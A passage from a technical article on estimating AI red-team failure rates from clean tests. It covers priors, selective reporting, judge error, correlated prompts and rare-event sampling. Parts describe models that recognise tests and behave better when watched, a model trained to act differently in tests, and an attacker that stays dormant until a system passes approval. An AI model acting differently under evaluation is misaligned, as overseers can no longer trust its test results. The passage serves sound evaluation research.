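| 10 | 35% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 25 | under 0.001% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

With 25 failures, the mixture works as intended, moving the weight to the uniform part and bringing the estimate close to the observed rate. But the uniform part gets most of the weight only with ten or more failures, and at ten the observed rate is already twenty times the optimistic prior's mean. With three failures, the mixture barely corrects the estimate, and with none it leaves the optimistic prior's bound of 0.19% in place.

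The mixture therefore helps when a test finds more failures than expected, but it doesn't protect against unearned optimism. A clean test removes nearly all of the 10% weight the tester put on the uniform prior, because a clean test is so improbable under that prior. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Weru and colleagues warn that a very vague part may look harmless but leaves a high weight on the informative part. They describe the uniform and Jeffreys priors as standard choices for the vague part when estimating rates. Using the Jeffreys prior here would still leave 99.6% of the weight on the optimistic part after a clean test.

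*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) finds that even nearly noninformative Beta distributions can serve as the vague part if the analyst chooses their shape and weight together. But its example uses an informative prior centred on 50%. For the fraud test, the tester would have to start with a weight of 97.5% on the uniform part to still have 10% there after a clean test, which would leave an initial weight of only 2.5% for the part based on earlier models.

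Replacing the uniform part with the broad prior works better. A clean test is then fairly likely under both parts, so it does not eliminate either. With equal starting weights, the optimistic part's weight rises only to 70% after a clean test, and the upper bound is 0.24%. The optimistic prior still has a lot of influence, but that influence now depends mainly on its starting weight, which others can see and dispute.

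A mixture prior's effective sample size, the number of trials it counts as, is also harder to report. *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, a post on Gelman's blog, describes a theorem that a mixture's effective sample size never exceeds that of any of its parts. The uniform part of the original mixture counts as two trials, so by this measure the whole mixture counts as at most two. But after a test with no failures, the mixture acts almost exactly like the optimistic prior, which counts as 500. The FDA advises recalculating the effective sample size after a clinical trial when a prior adapts to the data in this way.

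### Could a developer pick a flattering prior?

A developer could use the optimistic prior to publish a bound of 0.19% after a test that supports only 0.60% without a prior. Jon Baron raised the same concern about policy research in an exchange that Gelman (2017) published. He thought researchers were usually too optimistic about earlier evidence, and that priors would let them build this optimism into new results.

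Gelman replied that every modelling choice needs a "paper trail", so anyone who wants to bias the result with a prior has to state it in the methods section, where readers can attack it. Baron was not convinced that readers would notice. For red-team tests, Gelman's answer is strong only if developers do more than say they used a weakly informative prior. They would have to publish enough for an outsider to repeat the analysis, including the failure counts of earlier models.

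Publishing the prior also does little good if the developer chose it after seeing the results. In their paper with the example of beautiful parents, Gelman and colleagues imagine a researcher who gets an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, decides that 0.3 makes sense, and counts the same data twice by centring the prior there. They also discuss an analyst who plans to use a default prior but switches to an informative one when all 75 trials succeed. They call this incoherent, because the analyst would already have needed the informative prior after the first few trials. They accept that this happens in practice, but say the analyst must then justify the prior without referring to the data.

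A red-team developer can avoid this by registering the prior, and the analysis it will use if the test is clean, before the test. Registration should also cover the choice of earlier data. If the developer in the fraud example used only the latest model's 2 failures in 500 trials, and counted those 500 trials as 50, the prior would be Beta(0.2,49.8). After a clean test, its bound would be 0.19%, the same as under the optimistic prior, which is worth ten times as many trials. The FDA asks companies to set their rules for including earlier studies before they search for them, and to show that they did not prefer the favourable ones. It adds that companies can sometimes benefit from deciding how to borrow from earlier trials before they see those trials' results.

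Registering a prior protects less when the developer already knows how the model behaves. A company that has used a model internally for weeks can register a flattering prior with little risk that the formal test will contradict it. It is safer for a regulator or an independent panel to set the prior. The FDA already expects drug companies to agree on an informative prior with the agency in advance, and says that formally eliciting experts' judgements may help in deciding how much earlier data should count. Such priors can affect real decisions. For example, the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, formally included data from an earlier trial. Outsiders may set too pessimistic a prior, since delaying a safe model does them little harm, so the developer should be able to argue against their prior in public.

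Discounting earlier results is a useful safeguard when those results are good. Suppose the three earlier models had passed all 1,500 trials. Starting from the Jeffreys prior and counting those trials in full, the developer could claim a bound of 0.10% after 500 more clean trials, even if the new model had changed greatly. Counting only 1/30 of them raises the bound to 0.35%. But if the earlier models did fail, discounting can make the new model look safer than it is, and the regulator should insist on a starting prior such as Kerman's.

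Whoever sets the prior can also check how it performs if the failure rate is higher than hoped. The FDA asks companies to simulate their trials under a wide range of assumptions, including ones that conflict with the prior. For the fraud test, an obvious case to simulate is a new model that is no safer than the last one, with a true failure rate of 0.4%. The 95% upper bound would then be below the true rate in 13% of tests with the broad prior and 41% with the optimistic prior.

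## What if red-team results are not random draws?

Every posterior so far uses a binomial likelihood, which assumes that testers draw trials independently from one sampling frame and score each trial without error. Real red-team tests usually break at least one of these assumptions. A better prior on p rarely corrects for this, because the data then measure something other than p. The tester usually has to add another unknown to the model, such as the judge's error rate, and give it a prior too.

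### Testers look for failures

Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause failures, so the failure rate they find is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI warns of this for its challenging prompts.

Testing a new model on prompts chosen because an old model failed on them can also make the new model look like an improvement when it isn't. Suppose failure rates across prompts follow a Beta(0.5,50) distribution, and testers try each prompt once on the old model and keep only those on which it failed. The old model's recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100%. A new model with the same failure rate on each prompt would fail on about 2.9% of them, and so would the old model if the testers ran it again.

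A test can also make the failure rate look too low. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which a harmless instruction becomes dangerous because of something in the scene. In one task, a robot has to put items away in a fridge, and one item is a Salmonella culture. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes when they only described in a chat what a robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but did not measurably increase for the three closed-weight models, so no single correction factor could turn these chat results into rates for robot control.

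Testers can correct for selection if they know how likely they were to pick each prompt. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how common rule-breaking posts are. The company samples risky-looking posts more often, then gives each sampled post a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection.

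Suppose 1% of real requests look risky, and testers draw 500 requests from that 1% and 500 from the rest. They find 10 failures among the risky requests and none among the others. The raw failure rate is 1%, but weighting each group by its share of real requests gives 1% of 2%, or 0.02%. The prior still matters because testers found no failures in the group that makes up 99% of traffic. With separate Jeffreys priors for the two groups, the posterior mean is 0.12%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the imaginary half-failure that the prior adds to the ordinary requests.

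Weighting cannot help with requests that the testers had no chance of picking. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that links the tested population to the population in use. Suppose the sampling frame leaves out one use in 1,000, perhaps because nobody tested a certain language. The model might always fail on those uses, so the data alone can't support a bound below 0.1%, however large the test is. More trials reduce only the uncertainty about the population sampled, as *ASSERT* (2026) stresses for audits that use generated conversations. A prior on the failure rate in the missing language would lower the bound, but the test would never update it.

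Public incident reports can't supply a failure rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects disclosed failures of AI agents but doesn't count the runs that went well, and it warns against treating its failure counts as rates.

### Stopping rules and selective reporting

Red-teamers may stop at the first failure they find or continue until they run out of time. A stopping rule that depends only on the recorded results leaves the posterior unchanged. The probability of those results is p^y(1-p)^(n-y) times the probability that the testers would continue and stop where they did. The second factor does not depend on p, so it cancels when we normalize the posterior.

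A team whose only failure comes on attack 500 therefore gets the same posterior with the same prior, whether it planned 500 attacks or planned to stop at the first failure. But the exact frequentist upper bound depends on the plan. It is 0.95% if the team planned 500 attacks and 0.60% if it planned to stop at the first failure.

Raw failure rates are too high on average when tests stop at the first failure. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and many teams stop this way, their observed rates average 0.69%, about seven times too high. Teams that happen to find a failure early report very high rates, which pull up the average.

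The posterior does change if testers leave out results. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of 500 trials and publishes only a clean one. At a true failure rate of 0.60%, a single test is clean 5% of the time, but at least one of 20 is clean 64% of the time. The likelihood for the published result is

1 - (1 - (1-p)^500)^20,

and the 95% upper bound doubles from 0.60% to 1.2%. Readers can make this correction only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

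Dropping trials has a similar effect. If 20 of 500 agent runs crash and the other 480 are clean, the failure rate is 0% among the scored runs but could be as high as 4% among all runs. Developers also patch the failures that red-teamers find, then rerun the same prompts. A clean rerun is good evidence that the patch works on those prompts but much weaker evidence that it works on others.

Testers may also choose each trial based on earlier results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several milestones. Its guarantee holds even if testers use earlier results to choose the next milestone and decide when to stop, as long as each trial's success probability stays the same whatever happened before it. If testers choose the pass rule after seeing results, they have to recalculate the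 guarantee.

An attacker who learns from failures doesn't choose probes at random, so Kaur counts such an attacker's whole campaign as one trial. Five unsuccessful campaigns of 100 probes each give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that a new campaign succeeds. Counting the 500 probes separately would give an upper bound of 0.60% per probe.

A red-team campaign that fails to break a model can still be strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. But the team needs to estimate both percentages, the first by testing reference models that have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

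### Prompts that share a template

Testers often write a few attack templates and fill each one with many different requests. A template that works once will probably work again, so the trials are correlated. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (m-1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between two trials that share a template.

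With 500 prompts from 25 templates, m is 20. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 48 independent trials. The upper bound after a test with no failures rises from 0.60% to about 6%. Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps, because the effective number of trials cannot exceed 25/0.5, or 50.

Kaur warns that the design effect is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template's failure rate is drawn from a shared Beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives an upper bound of 3.3%. This differs from the design-effect bound because the correlation does not fully determine how failures are spread across templates.

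| How failure rates vary across the templates | Correlation | 95% upper bound on the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| All templates have the same rate | 0 | 0.60% |
| A few always fail, and the rest share a low rate | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| Rates follow a Beta distribution | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| Some fail about half the time, and the rest never fail | 0.5 | 6.0% |
| Each template either always fails or never fails | 1 | 11.3% |

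The 1.1% and 6.0% are the lowest and highest possible bounds for a correlation of 0.5. As with repeated samples of one prompt, a test with no failures can't show which pattern is right, so the choice has to come from the prior.

Alt avoids the problem by treating each task, rather than each episode, as the unit of analysis. The 33-percentage-point increase from chat to robot control then has a 95% interval of 22 to 43 points. Treating the 1,300 episodes as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 28 to 38 points.

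Dependence causes larger errors when a harm takes several steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of two milestones. If the chances are independent, it passes both once in 10,000 attempts. If both depend entirely on the same hidden cause, such as a flaw in the sandbox, it passes both once in 100 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume there are no such causes, because testing each milestone separately would not reveal them.

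They also reanalyse a published test in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the result gives 97.5% confidence that its probability of completion is below 1% for up to 185 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10 attempts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An automated judge usually scores the trials, and it can err in both directions. Let s be the share of real failures that it catches and g the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The probability that it flags a trial is

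q = sp + g(1-p).

Suppose a model has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. In a million trials, the judge would correctly flag 90 failures and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless answers. Only about 8% of its flags would be right, and the flagged rate would be about 11 times the failure rate.

Real judges can be worse than this. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared two AI judges with human labels and found that one judge falsely flagged 1 of 200 answers and the other falsely flagged 3. At a false-flag rate of 1 in 200 and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 98% of flags would be wrong. Even a judge with no false flags in 200 harmless answers could have a false-flag rate of 1.5%.

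Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

p = (q-g)/(s-g).

If the estimate of g, the judge's false-flag rate, is too high, the corrected failure rate can be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because g was estimated from only three labels.

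A Bayesian model avoids negative rates. For k flags in n trials, the likelihood is q^k(1-q)^(n-k), with q given by the formula above. The tester multiplies this likelihood by the prior for p and by Beta distributions for s and g based on human-labelled answers. For example, if the judge caught 45 of 50 known failures, a uniform prior on s becomes Beta(46,6). Averaging over s and g then gives the posterior for p.

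When the judge flags nothing, there are no false flags to correct, and the bound depends mainly on s. The table uses a uniform prior on p and 500 trials without a flag.

| What the tester knows about s | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| The judge catches every failure | 0.60% |
| It caught 45 of 50 known failures | 0.68% |
| It catches 20% of failures | 3.0% |
| Nothing (uniform prior on s) | 71% |

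*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, argues that a judge's report of 0% cannot bound the true failure rate at all without independent human labels. The last row supports this, because its bound of 71% comes almost entirely from the two priors.

When a larger test produces some flags, the false-flag rate g becomes the main problem. With 100,000 trials and the judge described above, we expect about 9 correct flags and 100 false ones. If the tester estimated g from 2 false flags in 2,000 harmless answers, the 95% interval for g runs from 0.01% to 0.36%. The 109 flags are then compatible with any failure rate p from zero to about 0.11%, so the estimate of p depends largely on its prior.

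*Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. With a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 trials, this judge would flag 0.109% of trials for a model at the limit and 0.100% for a model that never fails. Even if the tester knew s and g exactly, they would need about 800,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

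Having people check all 109 flags takes much less work. This removes the false flags but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would find few of these missed failures, because they make up only about one answer in 100,000. Testers therefore have to estimate s from failures they already know about and assume that the judge catches new ones equally often.

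Judge error and correlated trials can occur in the same test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both by repeatedly resampling whole papers and the judge's error rates. This method fails if the judge flags nothing, because every resample also contains no flags. A Bayesian model with priors for s and for the variation across templates still gives an estimate in that case.

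### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues point out that this can bias test results in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects a grader, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences.

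Alt found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% of other episodes. Suspicion may not explain the whole difference, since some tasks could both look more artificial and be easier to handle safely.

We can represent the worrying case by assuming that the model recognises a share d of the trials as tests and never fails in those. The failure rate in the test is then (1-d)p, where p is the rate in use, just as it would be if a judge missed a share d of the failures. After 500 clean trials, the upper bound on p is 3.0% if d is 80%, and if d is completely unknown, it is 71% under the same uniform priors.

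Estimating d is difficult. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 2.3% of the time. When the institute asked them afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. For Opus 4.6, setting d to 2.3% gives a bound of 0.61% after 500 clean trials, while setting it to 45.5% gives 1.1%.

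A model can recognise a test without changing what it does, so neither figure is really d. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. One 2026 study found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But other researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, and an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

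Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios and the model often said it was in a test, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). Even if the model had not recognized the tests, if the variants of each scenario always gave the same result, a record of no failures would amount to only three trials, with an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

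A prior on d makes the assumption explicit, but a test with no failures can't show whether a model is safe or only behaves well in tests. Telling these apart requires evidence from real use, or from tests the model can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI's simulated deployments are attractive partly for this reason.

### A passed test and the uses after it

Failure rates can also change after the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who leaves a system alone until it passes its safety test and then attacks. Suppose a pass leads to H uses without further inspection, an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1-γ, and the attack raises the failure rate from p to v. The expected number of extra failures is then at least

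H(v-p)(1-γ).

If a system has a 95% chance of passing the test, is used ten million times after it passes, and is subject to an attack that raises its failure rate by one percentage point, the expected number of extra failures is 95,000. A stricter test with the same pass probability would not reduce this number. The proof assumes that the attacker can tell when the system has passed, keeps access to it afterwards, and faces no risk that the developer will withdraw approval.

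Singh tested this with a simulated banking agent that had already passed. With the attack on, the agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none of 191 with it off. In another experiment, monitoring that could shut the agent down reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, partly because shutdowns roughly halved the number of tasks the agent carried out.

No prior on the failure rate before approval covers an attacker that stays dormant until after approval. An analyst could assign a probability to such an attacker's existence, but a passed test would not change that probability, because the results would be the same whether or not the attacker existed.

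Singh also audited how eight developers reported zero or near-zero results in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Only three of the selected claims included a count. The last column adds the 95% upper bound that each of these three would support if its units were independent random draws.

| Developer and model | Reported result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs succeeded on one task | 26% |
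| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks solved, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges solved, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

The three bounds are not comparable because their units differ. The first is for repeated runs of one task, while the other two are for new tasks or challenges, each with several attempts. The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. The audit took only one claim per developer, so it does not show how common it is to omit denominators, and the same developers may report them elsewhere. In Kaur's preliminary check of nine disclosures, only one result had exact counts of both failures and trials, and none had the information needed to allow for correlated trials.

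Newer claims can have the same problem. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not give the number of cases alongside the claim. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a honeypot test in which Astra also had no failures, because the model reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the trials. Discarding half of the trials would roughly double the upper bound on the failure rate, but a reader cannot calculate either bound from the percentage alone. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, 0% could mean no failures in 20 trials or 4 failures in 1,000.

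## What can be claimed when no single prior can be defended?

If a developer and a regulator still disagree about the prior after a test, they can drop it, compare the results from several priors, or commit only to the part of a prior that both accept. They can also collect data on much lower rates, which makes the prior matter less.

### The exact bound on its own

After 500 clean trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.60%. This bound needs no prior, but it supports very few predictions. We can conclude with 95% confidence only that a second test of the same size has at least a 5% chance of being clean, which is the chance at a rate of 0.60%. For ten million uses, the bound limits expected failures to about 60,000 but gives no lower limit or best estimate.

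The bound also leaves out all evidence from outside the test, such as the records of earlier models. Frequentist methods can combine several clean tests, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do for the milestones of a dangerous task. But to make a claim about deployment, they have to assume, without checking it in the test, that an agent's chance of passing each milestone is no higher in real use than from the test's prepared starting points.

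### A range over several priors

If testers can't agree on one prior, they can agree on a list of priors and report the lowest and highest results. The table shows these for the six priors from the credit card fraud example, after 0 failures in 500 trials.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.19% | 0.60% |
| Chance that the next 500 trials are clean | 50% | 82% |
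| Probability that p is below 1 in a million | 0.02% | 3.6% |

The width of the range depends on the question. All six priors give at least a 99% probability that p is below 1%, so a regulator with a 1% limit doesn't need to choose between them. But adding the prior that is flat in log p with a floor of 10^-12 raises the highest figure in the last row from 3.6% to 66%. Testers should say that they can't answer the question in that row.

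Sometimes the decision depends on which prior in the range is used. The uniform and Jeffreys priors, for example, led to different decisions about whether to replace a deployed model that fails in 0.15% of trials with one that passed all 500. A little more testing can settle this case, because another 165 clean trials would bring the posterior mean under the uniform prior below 0.15%. If the deployed model instead failed once in 100,000 trials, the replacement would need about 100,000 clean trials, and the developer would probably have to decide without them. It could then keep the old model, or release the new one to a few users first.

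Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish two uses of a set of priors. Robust Bayesian analysis measures the gap between the highest and lowest results, and a small gap means that the choice of prior hardly matters. A conservative analysis uses only the worst result, to judge whether it is acceptable. The conservative analysis is usually more relevant to a release decision, since a wide gap does no harm if even the worst result is good enough.

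The choice of which priors to include can still make a model look safer. Leaving the uniform prior out of the six would lower the highest posterior mean from 0.20% to 0.15%. But a very wide set can make the range of estimates uninformative. Over all Beta priors with the weight of two trials, the posterior mean after 500 clean trials ranges from 0 to 0.40%, and the lower end stays at 0 however many more clean trials follow.

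Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply sets of priors to language models in a framework called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, under an operational profile, which is the mix of tasks that users bring. The framework groups tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. It uses results in one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain, but treats the domains as independent. It weights each domain and subdomain by its share of real use and reports an envelope of posterior distributions, with one posterior for each prior in the set.

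HIP-LLM makes predictions about a run of future tasks, which is closer to what a developer needs than a failure rate alone, and its operational profile makes the sampling frame explicit. But it assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next. After a test with no failures, the set of priors also has to include a range of assumptions about how much failure rates vary between subdomains.

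### One belief and the worst prior that fits it

Software engineers who assess safety systems have a method for people who hold one firm belief about p but can't justify a whole distribution. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the problem to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection, and the regulators accepted this figure. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

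Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a single belief stated by an expert, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit this belief, and the method finds the one that gives the worst posterior result.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts 90% of its probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on certain failure, so the mean failure rate is 10%. By this calculation, the Sizewell reasoning would have required 99.91% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

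Now suppose that a test of 500 trials finds no failures. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still consists of two points. One is y = 1 in 10,000, the highest rate that the 90% belief allows. The other is a higher rate z, which we choose to make the posterior mean as large as possible:

mean = [0.9 y(1-y)^500 + 0.1 z(1-z)^500] / [0.9 (1-y)^500 + 0.1 (1-z)^500].

The clean test nearly rules out a z close to 1, and a z just above y barely raises the mean. The mean is highest when z = 0.22%, which is about 0.2 percentage points (1/500) above the resulting mean.

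| Failure rate | Prior probability | Chance of 500 clean trials | Posterior probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 95% | 96.2% | 0.0096% |
| 0.22% | 10% | 34% | 3.8% | 0.0082% |

The worst-case mean is 0.018%, or about 1,800 expected failures in ten million uses. If the expert is only 50% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000, the higher point moves to 0.27% and has 22% of the posterior probability, which raises the worst-case mean to 0.066%, or about 6,600 expected failures.

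Both figures are well below the uniform prior's mean of 0.20%, even though they are worst cases. The difference comes from being 90% sure, before the test, that p is at most 1 in 10,000. That is a strong claim that needs evidence of its own, since the Jeffreys prior gives it only a 25% probability even after the clean test.

The worst-case mean falls quickly with the first few hundred clean trials and then levels off.

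| Clean trials | Worst-case mean, 90% confidence | Worst-case mean, 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.049% | 0.29% |
| 500 | 0.018% | 0.066% |
| 5,000 | 0.0108% | 0.0156% |
| 50,000 | 0.0101% | 0.0106% |

The claimed failure rate can never fall below 0.01%, because the expert has not said how probability is spread below that rate, and the worst prior puts all of it at 0.01%. To claim a lower rate, the expert also has to state a belief about a rate below 0.01%.

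There is good reason to ask for so little. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on safety-critical software rarely get such feedback. AI developers could get more of it than most, because they release models often and can compare their forecasts with failure rates in real use.

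### Where the worst case is too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough

The method helps much less when the tester can defend only a weak belief. In the fraud example, all three earlier models failed in at least 0.4% of trials, so nobody could defend 90% confidence that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower. The broad prior, Beta(0.5,50), gives that range a probability of only 8%. If a tester states this 8% and nothing more, the worst-case mean failure rate after 500 clean trials is 0.26%, which is higher than the mean under the uniform prior.

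The worst-case mean falls as the tester specifies more of the broad prior. If the tester adds that p is below 1 in 1,000 with a probability of 25% and below 1 in 100 with a probability of 68%, the worst-case mean falls to 0.15%. The full broad prior gives a mean of 0.09%, which is lower because it also fixes the shape between those points. A tester who can state three such probabilities but doesn't trust the curve that joins them should probably report both figures.

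Salako and Muhammad give an example with a larger increase in required testing. Under a uniform prior, software that handles 4,602 demands without a failure has a 99% probability of handling the next 46 as well. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, then in the worst case they need between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands to reach the same 99%, depending on where the ranges meet.

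The prior that is worst for one claim may be far from worst for another. In the example with 90% confidence, the two-point prior gives a posterior with 96% of its probability on a failure rate of 0.01%, so an analyst could mistakenly report 0.01% as a 95% upper bound. The true worst-case bound is 0.16%, which comes from a different prior that fits the same belief but puts the remaining 10% of its probability at 0.16%. With 50% confidence, the worst-case bound is 0.60%, the same as the exact frequentist bound. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking any figure from a worst-case posterior except the one it was built for.

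The same difference between claims appears in road safety. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, by Zhao, Robu and colleagues, applied conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. According to a summary of this line of work in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), it takes 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. Someone who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that target still needs 69 million. A strong belief therefore reduces the miles needed to support an upper bound by a factor of only four. In the red-team example, it also lowers the upper bound by a factor of about four, from 0.60% to 0.16%, but it lowers the mean to less than a tenth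 of the mean under the uniform prior.

A single failure can make the method useless. If one of the 500 trials fails, a prior with 90% of its probability on p = 0 still fits the stated belief, but the failure rules that part out. All the posterior probability then moves to the other 10%, which the worst prior can place arbitrarily close to p = 1. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can avoid this only by also stating that the system is probably good but not perfect. This is easy to defend for a language model that samples freely, since its failure rate can't be exactly zero, but the result then depends on how low a rate the belief allows.

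Taking the worst case over priors also does not protect against errors in the likelihood. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption of independent trials and finds that a long run of clean tests can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is below a bound. This is because a long clean run can result from strongly correlated trials as well as from a low failure rate.

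### Releasing a system in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use the worst case to plan a gradual release. They calculate how long a system can run before the worst-case probability of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and call this period the confidence horizon. If the system reaches the horizon safely, that evidence extends the horizon.

If an evaluator starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and then sees no failures in 500 trials, the probability of no failure stays above 90% for about 700 more uses, even under the least favorable prior consistent with that belief. This number of uses can never exceed about 1,050, however many clean trials follow, because the belief allows a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Such a guarantee is of little use for a chatbot with millions of users, where some failures are almost certain. It is useful for an agent that acts rarely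 but could do great damage, as long as someone would notice a failure.

The ceiling disappears if the prior gives some probability to p being exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is 50% sure that a system has no faults. After a clean period of any length, the worst-case probability of another equally long clean period is 83%. A permission system could justify such a belief for an AI agent.

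### Measuring rates below 1/n

All these methods use the same 500 passes. Testers who can measure probabilities instead of counting passes and failures can learn about much lower failure rates.

Reweighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, draws answers from a substitute distribution in which failures are more common. It then corrects for the substitution by giving each harmful answer a weight:

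weight = probability under the real model / probability under the substitute.

If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in a million under the real model and 1 in 100 under the substitute, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Adding these weights and dividing by the number of samples gives an estimate that is correct on average, provided that the substitute can produce every harmful answer the real model can.

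In an ideal case, if half of the sampled answers were harmful and all had a weight of 1/5,000, then 500 samples would measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 5%. Direct sampling would need about 5 million samples for the same precision. In practice, the weights vary a great deal, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, on both harmful requests and harmless questions that can prompt flattery or made-up answers.

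The comparison left out prompts for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it supports the method down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. Estimates far below that depend on the theory. Most outside testers also lack the model weights that the method needs.

Two later papers examine how such estimates go wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The importance-sampling methods often found no examples of the rarest events and estimated their probability as exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. The ranking depended on the penalty for estimating too low, and with a heavy penalty the method that overestimated could rank first. A safety team would usually want a heavy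 penalty and should treat an estimate of zero as a failed search.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, not from a substitute distribution. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers, allocates more of the remaining samples to groups that seem to be heading towards a failure, and adjusts the weights to compensate. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier. If testers later change their definition of a failure, they can reuse the same samples, whereas a substitute built for the old definition may miss the new failures.

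### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

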